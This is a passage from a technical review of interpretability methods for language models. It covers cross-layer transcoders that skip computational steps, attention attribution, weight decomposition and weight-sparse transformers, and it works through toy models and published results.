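To avoid this uncertainty, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small model by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The model has two MLP layers and no attention, and each of the following values has its own direction in the residual stream. Layer 0 computes

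$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

and layer 1 combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, layer 0 gives e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are both ReLU(−3) = 0. Layer 1 then gives i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the expression is true. Changing c to 1 makes h zero, and i becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

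| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both methods reproduced the outputs of the two layers perfectly. The PLT for layer 1 read e, f, g and h and was active only when the expression was true, like the real neuron. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features at layer 1 on any input.

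The CLT could do without them because one threshold can separate a complete input from all the others. The feature ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) has strength 1 on the first input in the table and 0 on the other fifteen. If it writes 1 to e and h at layer 0 and 1 to i at layer 1, it reproduces everything the model computes on that input. Eleven more such features would cover the other inputs on which any output is above zero. The trained CLT used only eight features. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true. The other four were active when one of the XORs was false, and their negative weights cancelled the wrong contributions.

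A graph from this CLT would therefore have arrows from the inputs to the XOR results and from the inputs to the final answer, but none from the XOR results to the answer. One can show that the graph is wrong by letting layer 0 run normally and removing e, f, g and h before layer 1 reads them. In the real model, i becomes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. In the CLT, i stays at 1 because the features that produce it read only a, b, c and d. Lange and colleagues report that cutting this connection breaks the original model.

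Ablating a CLT feature wouldn't have revealed the error. If we remove what the feature in the example writes to e and h, the real layer 1 stops producing i, as the graph predicts. The 0.72 correlation comes from ablations of this type, so it is good evidence that the graphs identify influential features, but weak evidence that they contain every step between those features.

The usual quality scores would also not reveal the error. The CLT's reconstruction is perfect, so its graphs have no error terms and would score the maximum of 1 on both replacement and completeness. Olah argues that there is a limit to how far transcoders can diverge from the model, because they have to match its real state after every step. That holds for PLTs, where each layer's output has to come from that layer's own input. A CLT also has to match every layer's output, but it can compute layer 1's output at layer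 0.

One reader thought the toy example would be more convincing if the CLT failed on inputs other than 1 and −1. The twelve-feature version described above does fail on a = 2, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1. The model computes e = 2 and i = 1, but none of the features that write to i is active. The reader cares about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange and colleagues agree that this test is useful but consider faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. I think the reader's standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict a model's answers, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model worked an answer out in steps.

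### Why the shortcut costs less

The CLT's training loss favours the shortcut. Its sparsity penalty treats all the vectors a feature writes as one long vector. For N vectors of length 1, the joined length is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers thus has a penalty of 4 per unit of strength, whereas 16 separate features would have a total penalty of 16. Writing to one more layer raises the penalty from 4 to about 4.12, while a new feature at that layer would add 1. These figures leave out the tanh function, which makes the increase even smaller for a feature that is already strong. Some CLTs limit the number of active features directly, and an extra vector doesn't count toward that limit.

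In the toy model, one faithful solution for the first input uses a layer-0 feature that writes e and h, with length √2, and a layer-1 feature that writes i, with length 1. The total penalty is 2.41, compared with √3, or 1.73, for a single layer-0 feature that writes all three.

In cross-layer superposition, several layers build up the same feature almost in parallel, so one shared feature is a fair description. In a multi-step circuit, a later layer reads an intermediate result and turns it into something else. The loss doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

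A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one for the same task, which limits how large a computation a CLT can replace with a shortcut. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, the step-by-step circuit needs 21 neurons, while a lookup table needs 1,024 features, one for each input that makes the expression true. A large dictionary can hold that many, and because the penalty applies only to active features, rarely used ones add almost nothing to it. With 30 pairs, the table would need over a billion features, more than any current CLT has. Shortcuts should therefore be most likely for computations with few common inputs. Lange and colleagues accept that the toy model may be unrepresentative for this reason.

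### Where CLT features sit in real models

If CLTs move computation into early features, early layers should have more active features than the others. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, aiming for 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, the number was similar at every layer, even though the researchers had trained the PLTs jointly with a summed loss to keep the comparison fair.

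In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got different results when they trained CLTs on a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their method keeps 360 features active per token, and how these are divided among the layers is learned during training.

| Layer of Qwen3-8B-Base | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.8 |
| 16 (the peak) | 14.36 |
| 36 (the last) | 0.90 |

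Most of this reflects how hard each layer is to reconstruct. Over layers 5 to 27, the number of active features correlated at 0.85 with the error of a CLT that had to use ten features at every layer. The first layers are easy to reconstruct but still got many features. Zhuo and colleagues say this fits Lange and colleagues' explanation that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. The last layers got few features of their own because features from earlier layers supplied part of their output. In a CLT with the JumpReLU design, which doesn't fix the number of active features, that number ranged from 1.35 to 28.49 per layer and also peaked at layer 16.

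The shift towards early layers also appears in a newer and larger model, but the middle layers keep most of their features. Zhuo and colleagues also report higher replacement and completeness scores for their design than for other CLT designs, but the XOR example shows that we can't tell from these scores whether their circuits skip steps.

Lange and colleagues also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using existing transcoders and 60 prompts (a figure caption gives 45). A third of the prompts were memorised texts, a third came from the researchers, and the rest were sentences from the internet. They added up the positive contributions to the top output token layer by layer, starting with features at layer 0. With PLTs, the total grew about evenly over the layers. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

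Some of this difference follows from how CLTs work. An edge from a CLT feature includes what the feature writes at every later layer, so a contribution that enters the stream at layer 20 is attributed to layer 1 if the feature reads from layer 1. A Copenhagen feature that the model only amplifies would therefore shift the totals in the same way as a skipped step. Different groups also trained the two sets of transcoders, so other training differences may contribute.

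*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked at CLT features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more closely a feature's encoder direction matched that of a real MLP neuron, the smaller the share of its output that went to later layers. This held at all four layers examined in each model. The pattern is consistent with the CLT skipping steps in the model's computation, but also with cross-layer superposition, in which no single neuron computes the whole feature.

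### The MIT licence

The two kinds of graph differ most clearly on a text that Gemma 2 2B has memorised, the MIT licence, which accompanies much open-source software. The licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Lange and colleagues traced how the model predicts "sell" after "and/or".

The PLT graph had two important groups of features. One promoted all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted other present-tense verbs, such as "edit" and "build". Together they raised the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. According to this graph, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text.

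The CLT graph also had a feature for forms of "sell" and one that was active at every comma in the list of verbs. Both received most of their input from features at layers 0 and 1, which either identified single tokens or were active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. On this account, the model looks up a memorised sequence.

The researchers then checked whether the verb features do anything outside the licence. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. When they steered the features with a strength of −0.7, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". On a made-up licence that the model couldn't have memorised, the same intervention shifted its predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

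This is good evidence that the direction influences verb forms in Gemma itself, since the researchers measured the effect on the original model's output. As with other steering results, it is weaker evidence that Gemma normally uses the direction when it recites the licence. One reader remarked that the CLT may simply have missed one middle-layer feature. Lange and colleagues replied that this was their point, since the loss makes such omissions likely. A single case can't show how often they occur.

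The researchers also acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may show the correct steps here. Nobody knows which steps Gemma takes, and the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

### When a single-layer transcoder invents a mechanism

Olah shows that a transcoder for one layer can indeed give a false account, in a note that he describes as very preliminary. His toy model outputs the absolute value of each input coordinate, which takes two neurons per coordinate:

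$$y_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_k)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a feature that detects p as a whole and outputs p, and the ordinary features for the first three coordinates stopped being active on p. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it uses one active feature instead of three. The original model processes p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model hasn't.

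The two mechanisms give the same output at p but different outputs near it. Suppose the memorising feature's strength is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 at p, and the feature writes that strength to each of the first three outputs. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the model's first three outputs become (1.1, 1, 1), while the transcoder's become (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

PLTs aren't a reliable standard for judging CLTs. In the perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the two scored about the same on the direction of the response. PLTs had a smaller squared error one layer after the change, but their errors then grew slightly faster. Still, Olah's result makes me somewhat more suspicious of the CLT's account of the MIT licence than of the PLTs'. The false mechanism in his example was a memorised one, and the licence is the kind of text that may occur many times in a transcoder's training data.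 If it did, the CLT could have memorised a sequence that Gemma handles partly with general grammar.

### Proposed fixes

The simplest proposal is to change the penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's vectors across layers, as the crosscoder loss does. The penalty for sixteen vectors of length 1 would then be 16 again. Lange and colleagues considered this the most promising next experiment but hadn't tried it.

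Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, experimented with it a little and did not see much difference in how active features were spread over the layers. The lengths of the features' vectors also varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh function harder to set. He suggested that an extra penalty on these lengths might help. His report is informal and gives no figures, and the spread of active features is only an indirect sign of skipped steps.

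The XOR example suggests why the change might have little effect. The table shows the penalty for each of the two solutions on the first input, with all strengths and constants set to 1.

| Solution | Joined length | Summed lengths | Summed lengths inside tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at each layer | 2.41 | 2.41 | 1.65 |
| One layer-0 feature that skips the step | 1.73 | 2.41 | 0.98 |

Summing the lengths only removes the shortcut's advantage, so the loss is the same for both solutions. If the sum goes inside a tanh, the shortcut has the lower loss again, because a feature that is already strong adds almost nothing to the loss by writing to another layer.

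Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps. Training would also take much less compute, because in a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs 3,240 sets of decoder weights, while a CLT limited to five layers per feature needs about 400. But a feature could still skip steps within its five layers, as the XOR shortcut does between two neighbouring layers, and a feature that the model actually maintains over 20 layers would appear several times in the graph.

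Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising large differences in the number of active features between layers, though this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does little. Training could instead reward features whose activity follows that of real neurons in the same layer.

Olah proposes comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes. Their Jacobians contain these responses, and training would add a penalty on the difference:

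$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. For the repeated input p, each of the first three real outputs depends only on its own input coordinate, while the memorising feature makes each depend on all three. The Jacobians therefore differ by 1 in six entries, and the penalty is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a language model would take far too much computation, but one can estimate the difference with much less by using the responses to random vectors. In the absolute-value model, adding the penalty removed the memorising feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted.

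The same comparison, applied to each layer, should catch the XOR shortcut. When the expression is true, i rises by 1 for each unit added to e, f, g or h, whereas a CLT without layer-1 features doesn't respond to them. Olah tested the method only on the absolute-value problem and sees two difficulties. A transcoder could learn features that are barely active but have large weights, which would improve its Jacobian without improving its mechanism. In a model with superposition, the real Jacobian also includes side effects of neurons shared by several features, so a perfect match would reproduce interference as well as mechanism.

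In existing CLTs, researchers can look for warning signs, such as a layer with no active features whose neurons clearly affect the output. The most direct test that Lange and colleagues recommend is inter-layer ablation, which removes what one layer passes to another, as in the XOR model. A feature should largely survive this if the two layers compute it in parallel, but disappear if the second layer needs an intermediate result from the first.

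A feature that a later layer only amplifies would also weaken, so researchers need to check the directions too. In the XOR model, e and i have perpendicular directions, which shows that layer 1 turns one feature into the other instead of only amplifying it. In a language model, path patching can cut the connection between two MLPs, but it also cuts everything else that passes between them. To test a single step, researchers first have to find the direction of the intermediate result, but a CLT that skips the step has no feature for that result.

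## What do traced circuits leave out?

An attribution graph can leave out important parts of a computation even if every step in it is correct. The method copies the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them, puts error nodes where the transcoder fails, includes only active features, and covers one output token at a time. Ameisen and colleagues give several examples where one of these gaps hides the most interesting step.

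### Why a head attends where it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" at the earlier token connect directly to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that token. Researchers studying small models had already explained this with induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph could count as a step backward here.

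The gap matters more when the whole task is to choose the right token. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, the answer "B" came mainly from a feature active on tokens following "(B)", which doesn't explain how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Searching by hand, they found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

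Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method for explaining attention, which they call QK attribution. Before softmax, a head's score for two positions depends on the residual stream $h_q$ at the position that attends and $h_k$ at the position it may attend to. If SAEs split both vectors into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

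$$h_q^\top W_{QK}\,h_k = \sum_{i,j} x_i\,y_j\,\big(f_i^\top W_{QK}\,f_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the attending position, and $y_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the other position.

In a made-up example, the second "Aunt" has a feature for titles before names, with strength 2. "Sally" has a "first name" feature with strength 3 and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature with strength 2. If the head's weights for pairing the "Aunt" feature with these two features are 0.5 and 1, "Sally" gets a score of 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 × 1 = 7. Another name, "Bob", has only the "first name" feature, also with strength 3, and gets a score of 3. After softmax, "Sally" receives 98% of the attention that the two names share.

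To use these scores, researchers also need to know which heads carried an edge of the graph. An edge that crosses five layers with 16 heads each can pass through one of the heads or none at every layer, which gives 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each route contains at most one head. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

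$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(f_t^\top O_h V_h f_s\big)\cdot A_h$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' strengths, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $A_h$ is its attention weight. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, which is the problem that transcoders were meant to solve.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads, which connected first names to the titles before them, had added the aunt-or-uncle feature to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from "Sally" only where it fed into the attention scores of the important heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because of self-repair. When they froze the attention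 patterns of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

On the multiple-choice question, the important attention heads connected "correct answer" features at option B, 1945, to features that represent being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Weakening the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C supported this account. The graph traced these features partly to others for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the rest of their origin.

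The method also revealed a mechanism that the researchers hadn't expected. When they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found that some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and other heads did so when they didn't. They found no clear evidence that Haiku first worked out a banana's colour and then compared it with the colour in the question. The features that supplied the information were similar for "yellow" and "red", so a graph without the heads would have missed the main difference. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 from incorrect ones.

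Kamath and colleagues point out that a position's score only partly explains how much a head attends to it, because softmax makes the result depend on the other positions' scores too. A head may attend to option B mainly because something lowered the scores of A and C. Their method computes those negative contributions too, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand. The account of the "Aunt Sally" prompt also leaves out word order, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

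Explaining one attention weight doesn't tell us what the head does in general, either. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at heads from Haiku across a broad range of texts. One head selects multiple-choice answers, but none of its top examples contained a multiple-choice question. Their best guess is that it generally copies content the model has marked as relevant, but they couldn't state this precisely enough to test it. Another head attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the tokenizer splits in two. Attributions for individual years suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years in the same sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

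Other groups are looking for more general descriptions. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies the low-dimensional signals in a token that cause a head to attend to it. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into readable rules about which combinations raise or lower the likelihood of an output feature.

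### Activity that no feature explains

A path traced back to an error node ends there. In one example, a user asked for malicious software in a message with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal just before the reply, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them.

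Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising because the message was unlike the text they trained the transcoder on. But it is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use circuit tracing on attacks against a model, since attackers often use unusual text on purpose.

The usual remedy is a larger dictionary, but its features tend to be narrower. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so none simply meant "say 'during'". Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. A graph from a larger dictionary may therefore have smaller errors but more nodes to group by hand.

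Kamath and colleagues got less overall error with SAEs at every layer than with two alternatives, which let errors build up from layer to layer. Error nodes can still hide important steps, as in the multiple-choice example.

A node's label can also be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues first took a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it. They could correct the label by checking the feature on every addition problem in the range they studied. A feature related to refusal can't be tested this completely.

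### Features that matter because they are inactive

Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question is about someone the model knows. To explain why a model invents facts about a person, we need to know why these features were inactive, but the graph leaves out inactive features by default.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives an input of 3 from any question about a person and is active above a threshold of 1. For a made-up name, "Michael Batkin", it has strength 3 and appears in the graph. For Michael Jordan, features for well-known people add −5, bringing the total to −2. The feature is inactive, so the graph shows neither the feature nor the connection that suppressed it.

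Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This reduces millions of inactive features to a manageable number, but researchers have to know what to vary. In this case, they had to suspect that familiarity with a name mattered.

Researchers could search for suppressed features without a hypothesis by ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this but don't report trying it. This method would miss a feature that two others suppress independently, because it would stay inactive when only one of them was ablated.

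### Reasoning over many tokens

If a model writes 400 tokens of reasoning before its answer, a graph for the answer treats those tokens as given. It can show that the answer depends on the number 42 in an earlier line, but explaining why the model wrote 42 requires another graph. Even a graph for each of the 400 tokens wouldn't directly show which reasoning steps mattered.

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, measure the influence of whole reasoning steps on one another. At each layer, they calculate how much an earlier token $k$ influences a later token $t$:

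$$I_{t \leftarrow k} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|A^{h}_{t,k}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial A^{h}_{t,k}}\right|$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $A^h_{t,k}$ is the attention weight of head $h$, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the model's loss on token $t$. A head with an attention weight of 0.4 and a derivative of −0.5 contributes 0.2. A head with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if changing that weight wouldn't affect the loss. Xu and colleagues rescale the values so the influences on each token add up to 1, then average them over all token pairs in two steps.

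One study compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. In shallow layers, the incorrect solutions depended mostly on the current step and its neighbours, and much less on the question and early steps. In deep layers, the influence of the reasoning faded in all solutions, but faster in the incorrect ones. The final summary then depended mainly on itself and the last few steps.

Xu and colleagues tried to repair both patterns while the model was running. In the first few layers, their method, StepFlow, sets a minimum for attention to earlier context. If the minimum for the question is 20% and it receives 5%, StepFlow raises its share to 20% and takes the difference from the current step. In the last few layers, StepFlow averages the attention value vectors from one step and adds a small multiple of that average to the residual stream at the start of the next. The method improved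 the accuracy of five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, most of all on competition problems that need long chains of reasoning.

The improvement suggests that stronger links to earlier steps help, but it doesn't prove that weak links caused the original mistakes. A reminder of the question could also help a model that had gone wrong for another reason. The length of the solutions may also affect the comparison. The influences on each token add up to 1, so each earlier token has less influence on average in a longer solution, even if the model uses the early steps just as well.

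These maps also contain much less detail than an attribution graph. They show that step 7 depends on step 3, but not which features carried the information. Because the formula takes absolute values, they also don't show whether step 3 supported or opposed what the model wrote. The two methods seem natural to combine. A map could identify the few steps worth tracing, and attribution graphs could then explain important tokens within them.

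### Decomposing weights instead of activations

All the graphs so far describe activations and need a separate method for attention. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead divide the model's weights into parts. Their method, called VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices that they call subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

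Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. For example, a matrix that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(2x_1, 3x_2)$ can be split into one subcomponent that doubles $x_1$ and another that triples $x_2$. On the input $(1, 0)$, the output is $(2, 0)$ with or without the second subcomponent, so that subcomponent isn't needed for this input.

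A second network estimates which subcomponents are necessary at each token. Training then removes the others, partly or completely, in random combinations and in the most damaging combinations a search can find. The model's output should stay nearly the same every time. Removing all of them at once would be a weaker test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. The logit stays the same if both are removed but changes if only one is, so VPD must count both as necessary.

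Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average token position needed 205 of them. When they allowed eight times as many subcomponents, VPD used nearly the same number, whereas the number of transcoder features grew with dictionary size. VPD may therefore avoid the narrow features that appeared in the "during" test.

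The same method works for attention, and it can find behaviour that several heads share. Earlier evidence suggested that such sharing is common. In preliminary results from an 18-layer model, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (*Progress on Attention*) found that they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy when they restricted each attention feature to a single head. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had little effect.

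They also built graphs of subcomponents for individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One graph for this prediction contained six subcomponents. Some carried information about gender from "princess", and the others responded to the verb "lost". A second graph, which also had to preserve the prediction under damaging removals of the subcomponents outside it, contained 150.

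| Probability of "her" | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| With the rest removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| With the most damaging partial removal the search found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph predicts "her" more confidently than the model does because it leaves out subcomponents that favour other words. It also leaves out the subcomponents that normally suppress those words, so the prediction collapses when the first group is restored without the second. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many published circuits probably have this weakness. However, the search can create combinations that no real text would produce. Some of the 150 subcomponents may be included only because of such combinations, and the researchers say complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. They also don't try to explain the whole graph.

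The method also doesn't account for all of the model's behaviour. With every subcomponent present, the prediction loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. With only those that the second network marked as at all necessary, it was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The subcomponents thus add up to nearly all of the weights, but the 205 or so selected per token miss a substantial part of what the model does. As in Kamath and colleagues' graphs, the edges come from derivatives and may not hold on other prompts.

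### Training models with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model to be easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

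They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, with the rest of the model fixed at its average activation. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Removing only these circuits from the sparse models severely damaged performance.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

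1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for double and a negative value for single ones.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second signal as its value, which tells the model which mark to write.

This explains both where the head attends and what it copies. It uses no replacement model, so it has no error nodes. Because the circuit consists of weights rather than features active on one prompt, it also includes negative connections that suppress something.

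Researchers used a circuit for closing nested lists to make a testable prediction. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a successful ablation because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error on inputs outside the original task.

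Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied in detail for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. On harder tasks, one concept was often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models to match the capabilities of frontier models.

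To study an existing model, researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. In a test on a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the existing model. The existing model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on predicting colons had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models share some usable representations, but not that both models compute those representations in the same way.

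The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a post about early-stage work, describes a method that keeps the original model and makes the connections between transcoder features sparse. During training, the method learns which earlier features each feature may depend on, and this set is the same for every prompt. Negative connections can remain, including those from features that always keep another feature inactive. The correction that Ameisen and colleagues use for misleading connections would hide these always-inhibiting connections.

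In tests on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, many of the connections made sense, but a feature for capitalised words after "of" depended on 169 earlier features. Most of these responded to "of" in different contexts. Many features also stopped activating during training, and reconstruction was poor. According to the post, clear benefits are likely only when a feature has fewer than about 20 connections.

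The table compares how far each approach repairs the gaps within a single prediction.

| Approach | Models tested | Attention | Unexplained activity | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Explains scores on individual prompts | Error nodes remain | Found by manual inspection |
| Parameter decomposition | 4 layers, 67 million parameters | Includes behaviour shared by several heads | Weights almost fully covered, behaviour only partly | Keeps subcomponents that hold back other predictions |
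| Weight-sparse training | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Included in the circuit | No error nodes, but tested mainly on simple tasks | Negative weights are visible |
| Sparsely connected CLTs | Pythia-70M | Patterns still come from the original model | Large reconstruction errors | Negative connections can remain |

None of the four has yet traced a long chain of written reasoning. Xu and colleagues traced such chains in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but did not identify the features involved.

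## Do models compute in successive steps over depth?

Most of the circuits in the earlier sections consist of steps that build on one another, such as the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Studies of whole layers, however, find that many layers make small, similar changes to the residual stream. The circuits suggest what *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) calls compositional assembly, in which layers build increasingly abstract representations out of earlier ones. The whole-layer studies suggest that layers gradually refine the representation along a smooth path.

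The two views differ on what extra layers do. If a model builds its answer in successive steps, a deeper model can take more steps in one pass, and harder problems should use more of its layers. If the layers only refine an answer, a deeper model takes smaller steps towards the same result.

### Stages of inference

In 2024, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark divided the forward pass into four stages, which they called detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. Roughly, the model combines tokens into larger units, builds features from the context, turns these into candidates for the next token and then narrows the candidates down. According to Csordás and colleagues, Lad and colleagues found that models depend heavily on their first and last layers, but that skipping a layer in between or swapping two neighbouring ones usually does little harm. Gromov and colleagues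 removed half the layers of a model with little effect on its MMLU score, a measure of general knowledge, but with a larger effect on mathematics.

These results suggest that many middle layers do similar work, but they don't rule out successive steps. If layer 5 identifies Texas and layer 15 uses it, swapping layers 8 and 9 leaves the two steps in order. Self-repair can also hide the effect of removing a layer that the model normally uses.

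### What each layer adds

Csordás and colleagues looked for evidence that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models compute in successive steps. They focused on mathematics, where removing layers reduces performance the most. Most of their main experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and only ten examples from GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

They first compared the length of each layer's contribution with the length of the residual stream it receives:

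$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

If the stream has length 10 and the layer adds a vector of length 2, the ratio is 0.2. If a later layer also adds a vector of length 2 but the stream has grown to length 40, the ratio is 0.05. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio stayed fairly steady over the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

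The direction of the contributions changed at the same depth. A contribution that points against the stream erases something, one that points along it strengthens what is there, and one at right angles adds something new. After the first few layers, the remaining layers in the first half of the model mostly erased what was in the stream, while those in the second half mostly strengthened it. This reading is rough because features overlap in superposition, and a layer that erases one feature while writing another would look as if it only erased.

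To find out which layers depend on one another, the researchers skipped a layer $s$ by setting $h_{s+1} = h_s$ and let the rest of the pass continue. With $\Delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ for a later layer's normal contribution and $\bar\Delta_l$ for its contribution after the skip, the effect on that layer is

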